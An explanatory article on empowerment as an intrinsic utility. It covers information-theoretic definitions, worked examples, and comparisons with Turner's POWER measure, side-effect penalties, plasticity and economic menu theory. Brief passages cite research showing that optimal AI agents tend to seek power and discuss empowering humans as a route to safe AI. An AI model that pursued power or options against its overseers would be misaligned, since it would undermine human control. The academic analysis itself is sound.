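# Empowerment as a measure of utility: the ability to pursue many goals, and how departures from it are judged

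## What empowerment measures and what it is compared with

Empowerment measures how much an agent could do from its current situation, whatever it turns out to want. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a bacterium, a person, a robot or a program playing a game. A situation is good in at least one respect if the agent could do many different things from it, and poor in that respect if nothing the agent does makes any difference. For example, a traveller with money and a passport is better placed than one without them, and an onlooker can judge this without knowing where either wants to go.

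Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, at the University of Hertfordshire, gave empowerment its mathematical form in two companion papers published in 2005. *Empowerment* applies channel capacity, a quantity from communication theory, to the link between an agent's actions and what the agent later senses. The researchers meant the result to serve as a utility function, a rule that gives each situation a number for how strongly the agent should prefer it. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* summarizes the advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

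### A utility that needs no task

Anyone who builds an adaptive system has to specify which situations it should prefer, using a rule called a utility function. A chess program might count pieces, and a thermostat might measure the distance from 20 degrees. Klyubin and colleagues began by objecting that designers had to write and adjust each utility function for one system and one task. Living things seem to face the same difficulty. Many organisms keep their temperature or sugar levels within bounds through homeostasis, which is a simple and general mechanism, but which variables are regulated, and how, had to evolve separately in each branch of life. Klyubin and colleagues also doubted that selection through death could supply enough feedback on its own, because populations are finite and often small. They conjectured that some utility function is both local (an individual can work it out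 without knowing the whole world) and universal (it applies to every species).

Their examples of narrower utilities were sugar for a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee and money for a person. All three increase options. Sugar lets the bacterium survive longer and so reach more places, status gives the chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money lets the person do more things. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) gives the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they decide this without imagining their whole lives with and without it. Salge and colleagues call the common element preparedness, and treat it as a proxy for an organism's prospects of surviving and reproducing. They acknowledge a drawback of not specifying a task. If a designer wants a machine to reach a particular state that offers few options, a machine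 that maximises empowerment will not go there.

The 2005 papers draw on two older ideas. One comes from the board game Othello, where strategy improved sharply once players discovered "mobility", the number of moves a player can make in a given position. Other things being equal, a position with more moves is better. The other is the psychologist James Gibson's account of perception, which holds that animals and people normally see places in terms of what they can perceive and do there, rather than as geometrical space. This gives a reason to count the available moves from the agent's own point of view. But the number of moves doesn't work as a general measure, because different actions can lead to the same result and the same action can lead to different results.

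### States, actions and bits

The *state* of a robot vacuum cleaner is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, such as its position, its battery charge and where the dust lies. An *action* is something the robot can do in one step, such as rolling one tile north or staying put. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action the robot takes in each state, or the probability of each action. For example, the robot might head for the charger when its charge is below 20% and for the nearest dust otherwise. A *reward* is a number the robot receives after a step, such as one point per tile cleaned. A *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At 0.9, a point one step away is worth 0.9 and a point two steps away is worth 0.81. The *horizon* is the number of steps ahead over which one counts actions and their effects, so a horizon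 of five moves excludes a tile six moves away. Points for clean tiles come from a task that somebody set, whereas an *intrinsic reward* depends only on the robot's own relation to its surroundings. For example, the robot could earn points for standing where it can reach many different tiles.

The rest of the vocabulary comes from information theory, which began with Shannon (1948). *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* treated communication as the problem of reproducing at one place a message chosen at another. *Entropy* is the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone has seen it, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over the possible outcomes and measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right.

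*Mutual information*, I(X;Y), is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average. It equals H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. The quantity is the same in both directions. Someone indoors can learn a good deal about whether it is raining by seeing whether umbrellas are open, and would learn just as much about the umbrellas from knowing whether it is raining.

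A *channel* is anything that turns an input into an output, perhaps with errors. Its *capacity* is the largest mutual information between input and output that any choice of input probabilities can achieve. Capacity depends on which variable is the input, because it assumes that someone can set the input at will. Opening umbrellas does not affect whether it rains, so the capacity from umbrellas to rain is zero. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions, over some horizon, to later states or observations.

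### Two small examples

Suppose a panel has eight buttons, and each always lights a different lamp. Knowing which button the agent pressed leaves no uncertainty about the lamp, so H(Y|X) is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of the lamp. That entropy is largest when all eight lamps are equally likely, at log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Salge and colleagues derive the general rule. Where actions are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach and tell apart. Each doubling of the outcomes therefore adds one bit. If an agent has a hundred actions that all lead to one perceived result, its empowerment is log₂ 1, or zero, and Klyubin and colleagues say that such an agent has no control over the world whatsoever.

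Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action, and capacity is the maximum over all the ways it could choose its actions. Suppose that three of four buttons light the left lamp and one lights the right. An agent that presses buttons at random lights the left lamp three times in four, and the mutual information is 0.81 bits. If it presses the right lamp's button half the time, both lamps are equally likely and the mutual information rises to 1 bit. This is the capacity, which depends only on the panel.

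Whether two outcomes can be told apart depends on whether we compare what the agent perceives or the states of the world. Turning a page with the left hand or the right leads to the same page, but the two look and feel different to the reader. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, though the patient never perceives any result. Klyubin and colleagues used the agent's own senses, so a difference the agent never perceives, directly or indirectly, adds nothing. Later authors often count states of the world instead. In the essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell supports the change because a mirror is enough to produce a high score if only the agent's senses count.

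The second example adds noise. A perfect two-way switch has a capacity of 1 bit. Suppose the switch instead does the opposite of what the user chooses 10% of the time, at random and without warning. Whichever setting the user chooses, the result is as uncertain as the lopsided coin above, so about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after the choice. Before the choice is known, the result has at most 1 bit of entropy, which it reaches when the user chooses each setting half the time. The capacity is therefore 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits. A 10% error rate removes nearly half the user's control because the user's choice gives no information about when the errors will happen.

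If the error rate rises to 50%, the outcome is random and the switch's capacity is zero. At 100%, the capacity is back to 1 bit, because an agent that knows the switch always does the opposite can control it perfectly. Empowerment is therefore high when an agent can choose from "many distinct actions, each with a predictable consequence", as Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) put it in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*.

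### What an agent could do and what it does

To find the capacity of the faulty switch, we imagine a user who picks each setting half the time. These calculations don't predict behavior, so actual users need not choose this way. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe this imagined user as a way to score a state, not a model of what a person will do in it.

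An agent that *seeks* empowerment uses the score as a reward and moves towards states where the score is high. On a mountain peak, a hiker could take any of many trails down, so an agent that seeks empowerment climbs to the peak and then has no reason to leave. An agent that exercises its control walks down, taking different trails on different days. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), who give this example in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call the control available at a state "potential empowerment" and the control that a given set of behaviours exerts from it "effective empowerment". Effective empowerment is a mutual information and involves no maximum. Strictly, "empowerment" on its own means potential empowerment, as in the 2005 definition, although Ji and colleagues observe that modern work does not always distinguish the two.

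A user who thinks the faulty switch works would put its capacity at 1 bit instead of 0.53. *Active Inference* (2026) calls the first figure "subjective" empowerment, the control an agent believes it has, and the second "objective" empowerment, the control it could have in principle. The paper also defines "true" empowerment, which is what the agent can actually do once its aims have narrowed the actions it will consider. A person who wants light, and so only ever chooses "on", has zero true empowerment, which is a good reason not to treat low true empowerment as a hardship.

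### Three baselines and three kinds of deviation

Researchers use empowerment and related measures of options as a point of comparison in three ways. The *baseline* is what something is compared with, and the *deviation* is the difference from it, but the meaning of both terms varies between uses.

Psychologists compare people's choices with a baseline, which is what an empowerment maximiser would choose in the same position. In the video game Little Alchemy 2, players combine elements to make new ones. Clay and life make a human, which leads to 83 further elements, while space and life make an alien, which leads to one. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) compares players' choices with a model that favours the human, and with rival models such as one that favours the elements a player has used least. (The study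 scores empowerment by counting elements, not by calculating channel capacity.) A player who makes the alien first has deviated from the baseline, but the deviation alone does not show why. The player may not care about further elements, or may not have guessed how few an alien leads to.

Comparing values is more abstract, because the baseline is an imagined agent that wants only options. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* traces the human drives for power, knowledge, status, curiosity and even fun to the pursuit of empowerment, and then lists the exceptions, chiefly sexual attraction, along with love and altruism towards family and allies. A deviation in values is something people want for its own sake, even if it leaves them with fewer options. Deviations in values and in choices don't always occur together. A student who drops a course because they mistakenly believe the certificate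 won't give them more options has made a choice that a well-informed maximiser would avoid, but may value options as much as anyone.

Research on side effects compares the options that remain after an agent acts with those that would have remained if it had done nothing. For example, a robot has to cross a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. If the robot breaks the vase, it loses access to every future with an intact vase, which it would have kept by standing still. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a penalty for such losses from the robot's reward. It treats the choice of which state to compare with and the choice of how to measure the distance from it as separate decisions, since each can go wrong on its own. Deviations count against the agent but are not forbidden. A robot must break eggs to make an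 omelette, and a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

### Four views of what the measure is for

Klyubin and colleagues regard influence over the future as a universal utility, worth seeking for any organism or machine when it has no more specific goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and measure it with POWER, an average over many possible reward functions. Cannell considers empowerment the core of human values, with a few deviations, and concludes that an AI that empowered people could be safe without a detailed model of those values. Krakovna and colleagues use lost options to measure the harm an agent causes as a side effect of its main task, and use an ordinary reward for the task itself.

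Klyubin and Turner both favour open options, but only Turner's kind of measure refers to goals. Klyubin's measure is channel capacity, and its formula contains no goals, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out. Measures like Turner's start from a family of goals and estimate how likely the agent would be to attain each one if it tried. With the faulty switch, someone who wants the light on and chooses "on" succeeds nine times in ten, and someone who wants it off does equally well, so the probability of attaining each goal is 0.9. The channel capacity is 0.53 bits regardless of whether anyone wants the light on or off.

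## Influence over the future as a universal utility

Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, use the example of a goalkeeper waiting for a penalty to explain why an agent without a task should prefer states with many options. The ball may go either way, so the sensible place to stand is the middle of the goal. Similarly, an agent in a state with many options can quickly reach most of the places it might suddenly need to be. Extra options are of little use to someone who already knows what they want, such as a person at a light switch who has decided to turn the light on.

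In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) suggest that empowerment could guide behaviour wherever a more specific drive has not evolved yet. If so, hunger and the avoidance of pain might have evolved over many generations from a general preference for having options.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, describe empowerment as a candidate for a proximate cause of behaviour, meaning a mechanism, such as curiosity, that produces the behaviour now. The ultimate cause of a behaviour is that it helped an animal's ancestors to reproduce. Empowerment could therefore have evolved because it helps on average, even if it sometimes leads an animal into harm. Salge and colleagues also identify forerunners of the idea. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster wrote, "I shall act always so as to increase the total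 number of choices." The psychologist Martin Seligman argued that people learn to avoid states where their actions seem to have random effects or none, and that being confined to such states can damage their mental health.

The words "everything else being equal" limit the advice to cases where the agent has no better reason to act. Klyubin and colleagues raise a counterexample themselves. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and a controller pushes the cart left or right. Empowerment is high when the pole is close to upright, but somebody might want the pole to fall to the right. They reply that a controller with an upright pole can easily let it fall to the right, while a controller with a fallen pole can't raise it again. This reply is good for an agent still waiting for its goal, but weaker once the goal is known. For example, a goalkeeper who sees the ball heading for the left corner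 should not go to the middle first.

### The n-step definition

Suppose an agent may do anything it likes for n steps. Its n-step empowerment is the largest number of bits that its actions can put into the sensor reading that follows:

E = max I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

Here the A's are the n actions, S is the sensor reading after the last of them, and the maximum is taken over every way of assigning probabilities to whole sequences of actions. An agent with five possible actions has 25 two-step sequences and 3,125 five-step sequences, and the formula treats each sequence as one action. Klyubin and colleagues represent death as a state in which all actions have the same effect, so a dead agent's empowerment is zero.

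Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes empowerment as combining variety, meaning many results are possible, and control, meaning the agent's choice determines which one happens. Kiefer compares empowerment with the maximum occupancy principle, an alternative general motive under which agents try to pass through as many different actions and states as they can. That principle can reward an agent for unpredictable results, whereas random variation in results adds nothing to empowerment.

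Random choice slightly understated the control available on the panel where three of four buttons lit the same lamp. Jung and colleagues give a more extreme case, an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state while the last leads to another. The agent can choose between two futures, but if it picks actions uniformly at random, the mutual information is only about 0.05 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), almost the same as if it had no choice. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, when the agent takes the odd action half the time.

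The problem gets worse as the horizon grows. In another of their examples, an agent starts with two distinct choices, but many longer sequences take it into a trap it can never leave. With uniform probabilities, the effective number of choices falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five steps, because most of the 32 possible sequences end in the trap. With the maximum, the number stays at 2.

### Finding the maximum

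The best probabilities are obvious for the faulty switch because its two settings are equally unreliable. For less symmetrical channels, researchers use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto devised independently. It starts with guessed probabilities and repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions with the most distinctive results.

Take a door that sticks. If the agent waits, the door stays shut, and if the agent pushes, the door opens half the time.

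1. Start by giving each action a probability of 0.5. The door then ends up shut with probability 0.75 and open with probability 0.25.
2. Give each action a score. For each possible result, divide its probability under that action by its overall probability and take the base-2 logarithm. Then average these logarithms, using the action's own probabilities as weights. Waiting scores log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415. Pushing scores ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.25), or 0.208.
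3. Average the two scores, using the probabilities of the actions as weights. This gives the mutual information for the current guess, 0.311 bits.
4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its score, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Waiting goes up to 0.536 and pushing goes down to 0.464.
5. Repeat from the second step with the new probabilities. The next pass gives 0.317 bits.

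The probabilities settle at 0.6 for waiting and 0.4 for pushing. Both actions then score 0.322, so shifting probability between them no longer helps, and the agent's empowerment is 0.322 bits. Waiting gets the larger share because its result is certain.

The first guess must give every action some probability, since a zero stays zero when multiplied. The amount of computation is a more serious limitation. Jung and colleagues report that the work in each pass grows with the square of the number of sequences, and an agent with five actions has almost ten million sequences at ten steps. This is why later researchers train neural networks to approximate empowerment.

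### Boxes and mazes

Klyubin and colleagues first tried the definition on agents that move around a square grid. At each step the agent moves one cell in any of four directions or stays where it is, and its sensor gives its position. Every action has one certain result, so empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, counting its own and the surrounding rings of 4, 8, 12 and so on. Its empowerment is 2.32 bits for one step, which reaches 5 cells, and 5.93 bits for five steps, which reach 61. On an endless empty grid the agent's empowerment is the same everywhere, so empowerment gives it no reason to prefer one cell over another.

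They then added a box that fills one cell. In some versions the box was fixed and in others the agent could push it, and the agent's sensor either reported the box's position or left it out. These are the ranges of five-step empowerment across the grid:

| | Agent perceives the box | Agent does not perceive the box |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.86 to 5.93 bits |
| Pushable box | 5.93 to 7.79 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |

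A fixed box blocks some paths, so an agent next to it can reach slightly fewer cells. It makes no difference whether the agent perceives the box, because the box never moves. If the box can be pushed, an agent that starts close to it can reach about 221 combinations of its own position and the box's, which gives it an extra 1.86 bits of empowerment. This gain disappears if the agent can't perceive the box, even though it moves the box just as much. Klyubin and colleagues did not have to tell the agent that boxes matter or change the formula between versions.

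Their other test was a maze of 100 cells. Ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 bits in the worst cells, where about 23 cells were within reach, to 6.41 bits in the best, where 85 were. Cells with high empowerment tended to have a short average distance to all the other cells. This is useful because average distance depends on the whole maze, while an agent can calculate its empowerment by looking only ten steps ahead. But the agreement depends on the maze being similar throughout. Salge and colleagues point out that something just beyond the horizon could make the local value misleading, and that nobody had established in general when that value is a good guide to the wider environment.

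Jung and colleagues added chance and a task, using a standard test problem in which a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid has to collect a passenger from one of four places and deliver them to another. A fifth of the taxi's moves go in a random direction. Three-step empowerment was generally high in the middle of the grid and low in the corners. It also rose around the waiting passenger, and around the destination once the passenger was in the car. A taxi driver would need to visit these places, but the calculation contained no reward for doing so. The rise at the destination is partly due to how the problem is set up, because a delivery ends the episode and puts the taxi back in the centre, which gives the driver an extra way to move.

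### The behavioural empowerment hypothesis

These examples show that high empowerment often coincides with what people would call a good position. Under the behavioural empowerment hypothesis, as Salge and colleagues state it, evolution has produced organisms that behave as if they were maximising their empowerment when they have no specific goal. In a stronger version, organisms actually compute their empowerment. Salge and colleagues do not endorse it for biology, and Klyubin and colleagues think it unlikely.

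The hypothesis would gain support if artificial agents that maximise empowerment behaved like animals in comparable situations, and if people tended to prefer states with high empowerment. It would also gain support if an organism could estimate its empowerment from information it has, and if the values stayed comparable after a small change to its body. It would count against the hypothesis if animals with no pressing need regularly moved to places where they could do less, or if their choices followed some other quantity more closely whenever the two predicted different behaviour.

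Researchers need to fix the horizon before running such a test. A predator spends energy and time chasing prey, so its empowerment falls in the short term, but a meal prolongs its life and gives it more options later. Klyubin and colleagues conclude that empowerment can account for the pursuit of specific targets if the horizon is long enough. A researcher who chose the horizon after seeing the behaviour could explain away almost any counterexample this way. Salge and colleagues accept that the hypothesis may be too general to test as it stands, and say that researchers would have to apply it to one situation at a time.

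They also hypothesize that the evolution of the body tends to increase an organism's empowerment. Fish that live in permanent darkness, for example, have no use for elaborate eyes. In a simulation, Klyubin and colleagues evolved a sensor for an agent that moved around a signal source. The sensor had up to 20 detectors and reported which one received the strongest signal. Up to 11 cells from the source, the best sensors were compact clusters that gave the agent's approximate position. At 12 cells or more, they were thin arcs that gave only the direction of the source. Nobody had designed either shape, so an engineer might well use empowerment to choose sensors. The simulation is weak evidence about nature, because the researchers selected the sensors for empowerment. As a better test, Salge and colleagues suggest evolving agents for some other purpose and checking whether their empowerment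 still rises.

### The choice of horizon and sensors

An agent with a one-step horizon can't distinguish an open field from a small room whose walls are one cell away. With a very long horizon, such as 100 steps, an agent in the maze could reach all 100 cells from any starting cell. Every cell would then have the same empowerment, log₂ 100 or 6.64 bits, so the agent would have no reason to prefer one over another.

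All states also look equally good to an agent whose sensor records every action it has ever taken, because each sequence of actions produces a different reading. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which all-knowing, all-powerful gods find no situation better than another and have to act through characters with limited knowledge and power. Jung and colleagues found a version of the problem in simulated machines whose positions vary continuously. Without noise, every action led to a position at least slightly different from the rest, so empowerment was always at its maximum. They added a little random noise, which amounts to giving the agent sensors of limited precision.

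The simplest way to inflate an agent's empowerment is to have something copy its actions, as a mirror or an echo does. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) describes an agent that chooses m binary digits, which a display then copies. The agent has m bits of empowerment over the display but learns nothing about a hidden fact that matters elsewhere. In the opposite case, an agent sees the hidden fact in full but has zero empowerment because its actions have no effect. Empowerment therefore does not show how much an agent knows about its surroundings, or whether its control is useful. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, an animal in total darkness evolves the ability to make a flash that its own eyes can see, and its empowerment rises even if the flash does not benefit it.

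The usual remedy is to choose which results count. Salge and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants an agent to value changing its location should calculate empowerment from a location sensor alone. Cannell's preference for states of the world over sensations solves the mirror problem. Both remedies work, but they leave an important decision to the designer, which weakens the claim that empowerment needs no tuning. *Keep Your Options Open* makes the more modest claim that the calculation is the same for every system once somebody has fixed the agent, its sensors and actions, their resolution and the horizon.

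### What the agent knows and can work out

Suppose a light switch works normally on half of all days and in reverse on the others. A user who doesn't know which kind of day it is has zero bits of control, because either setting turns the light on half the time. Knowing the kind of day raises this to 1 bit. Klyubin and colleagues call such knowledge a context and show that having it never lowers empowerment.

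An agent may be able to discover the context for itself. Klyubin and colleagues had a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, tilt its head at random while a sensor measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. They sometimes placed a book there. They searched for a two-state memory that would raise empowerment, as calculated from the robot's own actions and sensor readings. When the book clearly affected the robot's control, the best memories tended to recover nearly all the empowerment that the robot would have had from knowing directly whether the book was there.

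An agent can also overestimate its empowerment, as a user who trusts the faulty switch does, and may then pursue options that don't exist. Exploration helps with this, and *Active Inference* reports simulations in which an agent's subjective empowerment rose as it explored.

Some sequences of actions would succeed, but the agent could never work them out. A burglar facing a safe with a million combinations can physically dial any of them, so a calculation based on the true mechanism counts the open safe among the burglar's options. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) offer a way to exclude such options by taking the maximum over a restricted set of agents, such as those with limited memory or computing power. A smaller set can lower the result but not raise it. This correction is sensible, but it requires a theory of what a particular agent could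 figure out, which the original definition did not.

The 2005 definition also has the opposite fault: it leaves out things that agents can do, because it considers only action sequences that the agent chooses in advance and carries out without looking. Suppose a lamp comes on or stays off at random, with equal probability, and the agent then has one chance to press a button that reverses it. If the agent must decide beforehand whether to press, the lamp ends up on half the time either way, so the agent's empowerment is zero. If the agent can look first, it can choose whether the lamp ends up on or off, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

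Salge and colleagues expected that reacting to events would make little difference in most scenarios and would be much harder to calculate. In a fully predictable world it makes no difference at all, because looking tells a well-informed agent nothing new. It matters more where chance or other people are involved, which includes most of ordinary life. Abel and colleagues therefore adopt a later definition by Philippe Capdepuy, in which the maximum runs over policies that can react to observations. This version replaces mutual information with directed information:

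I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁)

For each step i, the sum adds the information that the actions so far provide about the newest observation O, beyond what the earlier observations already provided.

### Empowerment and plasticity

Directed information can also be measured in the other direction, from what an agent observes to what it does next. Abel and colleagues call this quantity *plasticity*. It is zero for an agent that plays the same sequence of moves whatever happens, and is higher the more an agent's moves depend on what it observes.

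"Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment" proves that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. The paper treats agent and environment as the same kind of object, because each receives and sends signals, so swapping the labels turns one quantity into the other. When Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's actions are Bob's observations, and her influence over him is the same as his responsiveness to her. If she has more chips, she can make more kinds of bet, which increases both her empowerment and how plastic Bob can be.

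Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent's influence on the world and the world's influence on the agent cannot both be at their maximum over the same period. The mutual information between actions and observations is the sum of the directed information in each direction, and this sum has a ceiling. If there are two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, agent and environment can share at most about one bit per step, and the more of it that comes from the world shaping the agent, the less is left for the agent to shape the world. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. At one end of the row, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse receives as much new information as possible but has no control. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing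 new from the light.

The theorem is about how a particular agent actually behaves in a particular environment, so it limits the control an agent exerts, which Ji and colleagues call effective empowerment. It does not show that an agent with many options must be unresponsive. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, Hadi's write-up of a seminar talk, reports Abel's point that an agent low in both plasticity and empowerment can increase either one without giving up the other. An agent can also alternate between the two, by trying something and then adjusting to what happened.

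Oddly, the definition gives every agent in a fully deterministic environment zero plasticity, because events could not have gone differently and so the agent's actions have nothing to depend on. A student who learns a great deal from a fixed course of recorded lectures would count as having none. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring the effect on an agent's memory or beliefs instead, and point out that a world may look random to an agent that can't remember all of it.

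Empowerment is incomplete as a universal utility because it measures control but not learning. Salge and colleagues say that an agent with high empowerment has no reason to learn more about its surroundings, even if it knows little about them, and they regard empowerment as a complement to curiosity. In the seminar, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik observed that children lose interest in a toy as soon as they have mastered it. She suggested that they seek *gains* in empowerment, which would explain why they give up that toy for one they don't fully control.

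## Power as the ability to attain many goals

A useless ability can raise empowerment, as with the animal that evolves the ability to flash in the dark. Anyone who thinks the animal has gained nothing is judging its options by the goals they serve. On this rival view, many options are good only because they make an agent more likely to get what it turns out to want. Economists studying how people choose between menus of options developed versions of this idea long before anyone defined empowerment.

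### Menus and future tastes

In economics, a *menu* is any set of options from which a person will later pick one. Someone who already knows what they will want cares only about the best item, so to them a combined menu is worth no more than the better of its two parts. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who never mind extra options and who sometimes value a combined menu more than either part. Kreps proved that, under one further condition of consistency, they choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. The value of a menu M is then its expected best choice:

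V(M) = Σ p(t) · max u(x, t)

The sum is over the possible future tastes t, each with probability p(t). A person with taste t would value item x at u(x, t), and the maximum is over the items on the menu.

Ahn and Sarver give the example of a diner who can't yet tell whether they will want steak or salad. Suppose the two are equally likely, and the diner will value the dish they want at 10 and the other at 4. A restaurant that serves only one of the dishes is worth 7 on average. A restaurant that serves both is worth 10, so the flexibility is worth 3. Adding a third dish that the diner would never choose leaves the restaurant's value at 10, but raises the diner's empowerment from 1 bit to 1.58 bits.

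Kreps's theorem describes people's choices, but different beliefs can lead to the same choices. Sadowski's *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) points out that the standard formulas can't separate a person's tastes from their beliefs about those tastes. A diner with a 10% chance of wanting fish very much may pay as much to keep it on the menu as a diner with a 20% chance of wanting it half as much. Ahn and Sarver address this by also using people's later choices. If diners anticipate their tastes correctly, their orders show how likely each taste is, and their choices between menus then show how strong it is. Comparing the two kinds of choice can also reveal a taste that a diner overlooked, as when somebody won't pay extra for a menu with fish and then orders the fish.

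### Counting options

Other economists ranked menus by how much freedom they give, rather than by how well the person choosing will do. Ryan (2012), in a set of lecture slides, explains that such a ranking puts menu A at least as high as menu B if A offers at least as much freedom of opportunity. The ranking takes the full list of possible options as given, so it leaves out "negative freedoms", such as freedom from interference by other people.

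Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for these rankings:

- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, since none of them offers a choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom.

Each axiom looks harmless, but together they allow only one ranking, by the number of options. For example, a menu with only coffee ranks equal to a menu with only juice, so adding tea to both leaves coffee and tea equal to juice and tea. Tea alone ranks equal to milk alone, so adding juice to both leaves juice and tea equal to juice and milk. Coffee and tea therefore rank equal to juice and milk. Similar steps work for larger menus. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the result a "naive principle". Empowerment gives the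 same ranking whenever each option leads to its own certain, distinguishable result.

The third axiom is doubtful when options resemble one another. A commuter who has only a train ranks equal in freedom to one who has only a red bus. If both gain a blue bus, the axiom implies that they still have equal freedom, but most people would rather have a train and a bus than two buses that differ only in colour. One response is to rank menus by how different their options are, although this can conflict with ranking them by the number of options.

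The economist Amartya Sen objected that counting options leaves out their quality. Three options that a person considers bad, awful and gruesome count for as much as three they consider good, excellent and superb. Kreps's formula avoids both problems, because a near-duplicate adds little to the expected best choice and a gruesome option adds nothing. But it isn't really a measure of freedom, because a prisoner who is certain to want porridge, and gets only porridge, scores as high as someone who can order any breakfast in the city.

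### POWER

Turner and colleagues' measure, POWER, is much like Kreps's formula, with reward functions in place of future tastes. The blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* suggests that people who talk about power often mean "one's ability to achieve goals in general". Philosophers call this the dispositional view, on which a rich person has power even if they never spend their money.

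Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state s, with discount factor γ, as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, which gives a reward for every state, and V* is the largest total of discounted rewards that an agent with that reward function could expect to collect from s. E is the average over reward functions drawn from a probability distribution that the researcher has to choose. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot control that reward. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, since the weights on the later steps, γ + γ² + γ³ + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ).

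Suppose an agent chooses between k doors, each leading to its own room that the agent can never leave. The rewards in the rooms are independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1. An optimal agent goes to the room with the highest reward and collects it at every later step. POWER is therefore the expected value of the largest of the k rewards, and the discount factor cancels out. The probability that all k rewards are below x is xᵏ, so the expected largest reward is the integral of 1 − xᵏ from 0 to 1, which is k/(k + 1).

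| Rooms | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.58 bits |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2 bits |
| 16 | 0.94 | 4 bits |
| 100 | 0.99 | 6.64 bits |

Empowerment and POWER both increase with the number of rooms, but at different rates. Each doubling adds one bit of empowerment, while POWER levels off because an agent with 16 rooms can already expect one of them to be nearly as good as possible. This difference can change an agent's choice when chance is involved. Suppose one corridor certainly leads to three rooms, while another is equally likely to lead to one room or to 16. The second corridor has more empowerment on average (2 bits against 1.58) but less POWER (0.72 against 0.75), so an agent that seeks empowerment would choose it, while one that seeks POWER would choose the first.

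### Options over time

POWER also depends on whether an agent can keep what it chooses. For example, one person can stay at home or go to a swimming pool but must spend a day at home after each visit, while another can stay at either place for as long as they like. On any later day, each could be in either place, so both have 1 bit of empowerment at every horizon. Turner and colleagues analyse an environment with this structure. With independent uniform rewards, the second person has a POWER of 2/3. The first has only (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at a discount factor γ of 0.9, because someone who prefers the pool can be there only every other day.

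Another of their examples concerns combinations of goals. A traveller has lunch in one of two towns and then settles in one of two cities. On the first railway, the choice of town determines the city. On the second, the traveller can reach either city from either town. Both railways offer two possible places at lunchtime and two afterwards, so empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon on both. POWER is higher on the second railway because a traveller who likes a particular town and a particular city can always have both. With a discount factor of 0.5 and independent uniform rewards, POWER is 0.67 on the second railway and 0.62 on the first.

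Turner and colleagues also describe a state whose empowerment keeps alternating as the horizon grows and never settles at a long-run value. They conclude that POWER suits such problems better, but acknowledge that a version of empowerment that measures the channel capacity from actions to whole sequences of events could handle them. On the second railway, that capacity would be 2 bits, one for the town and one for the city. These examples are therefore a good objection to looking only at where the agent ends up, but not to channel capacity in general.

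### The choice of reward distribution

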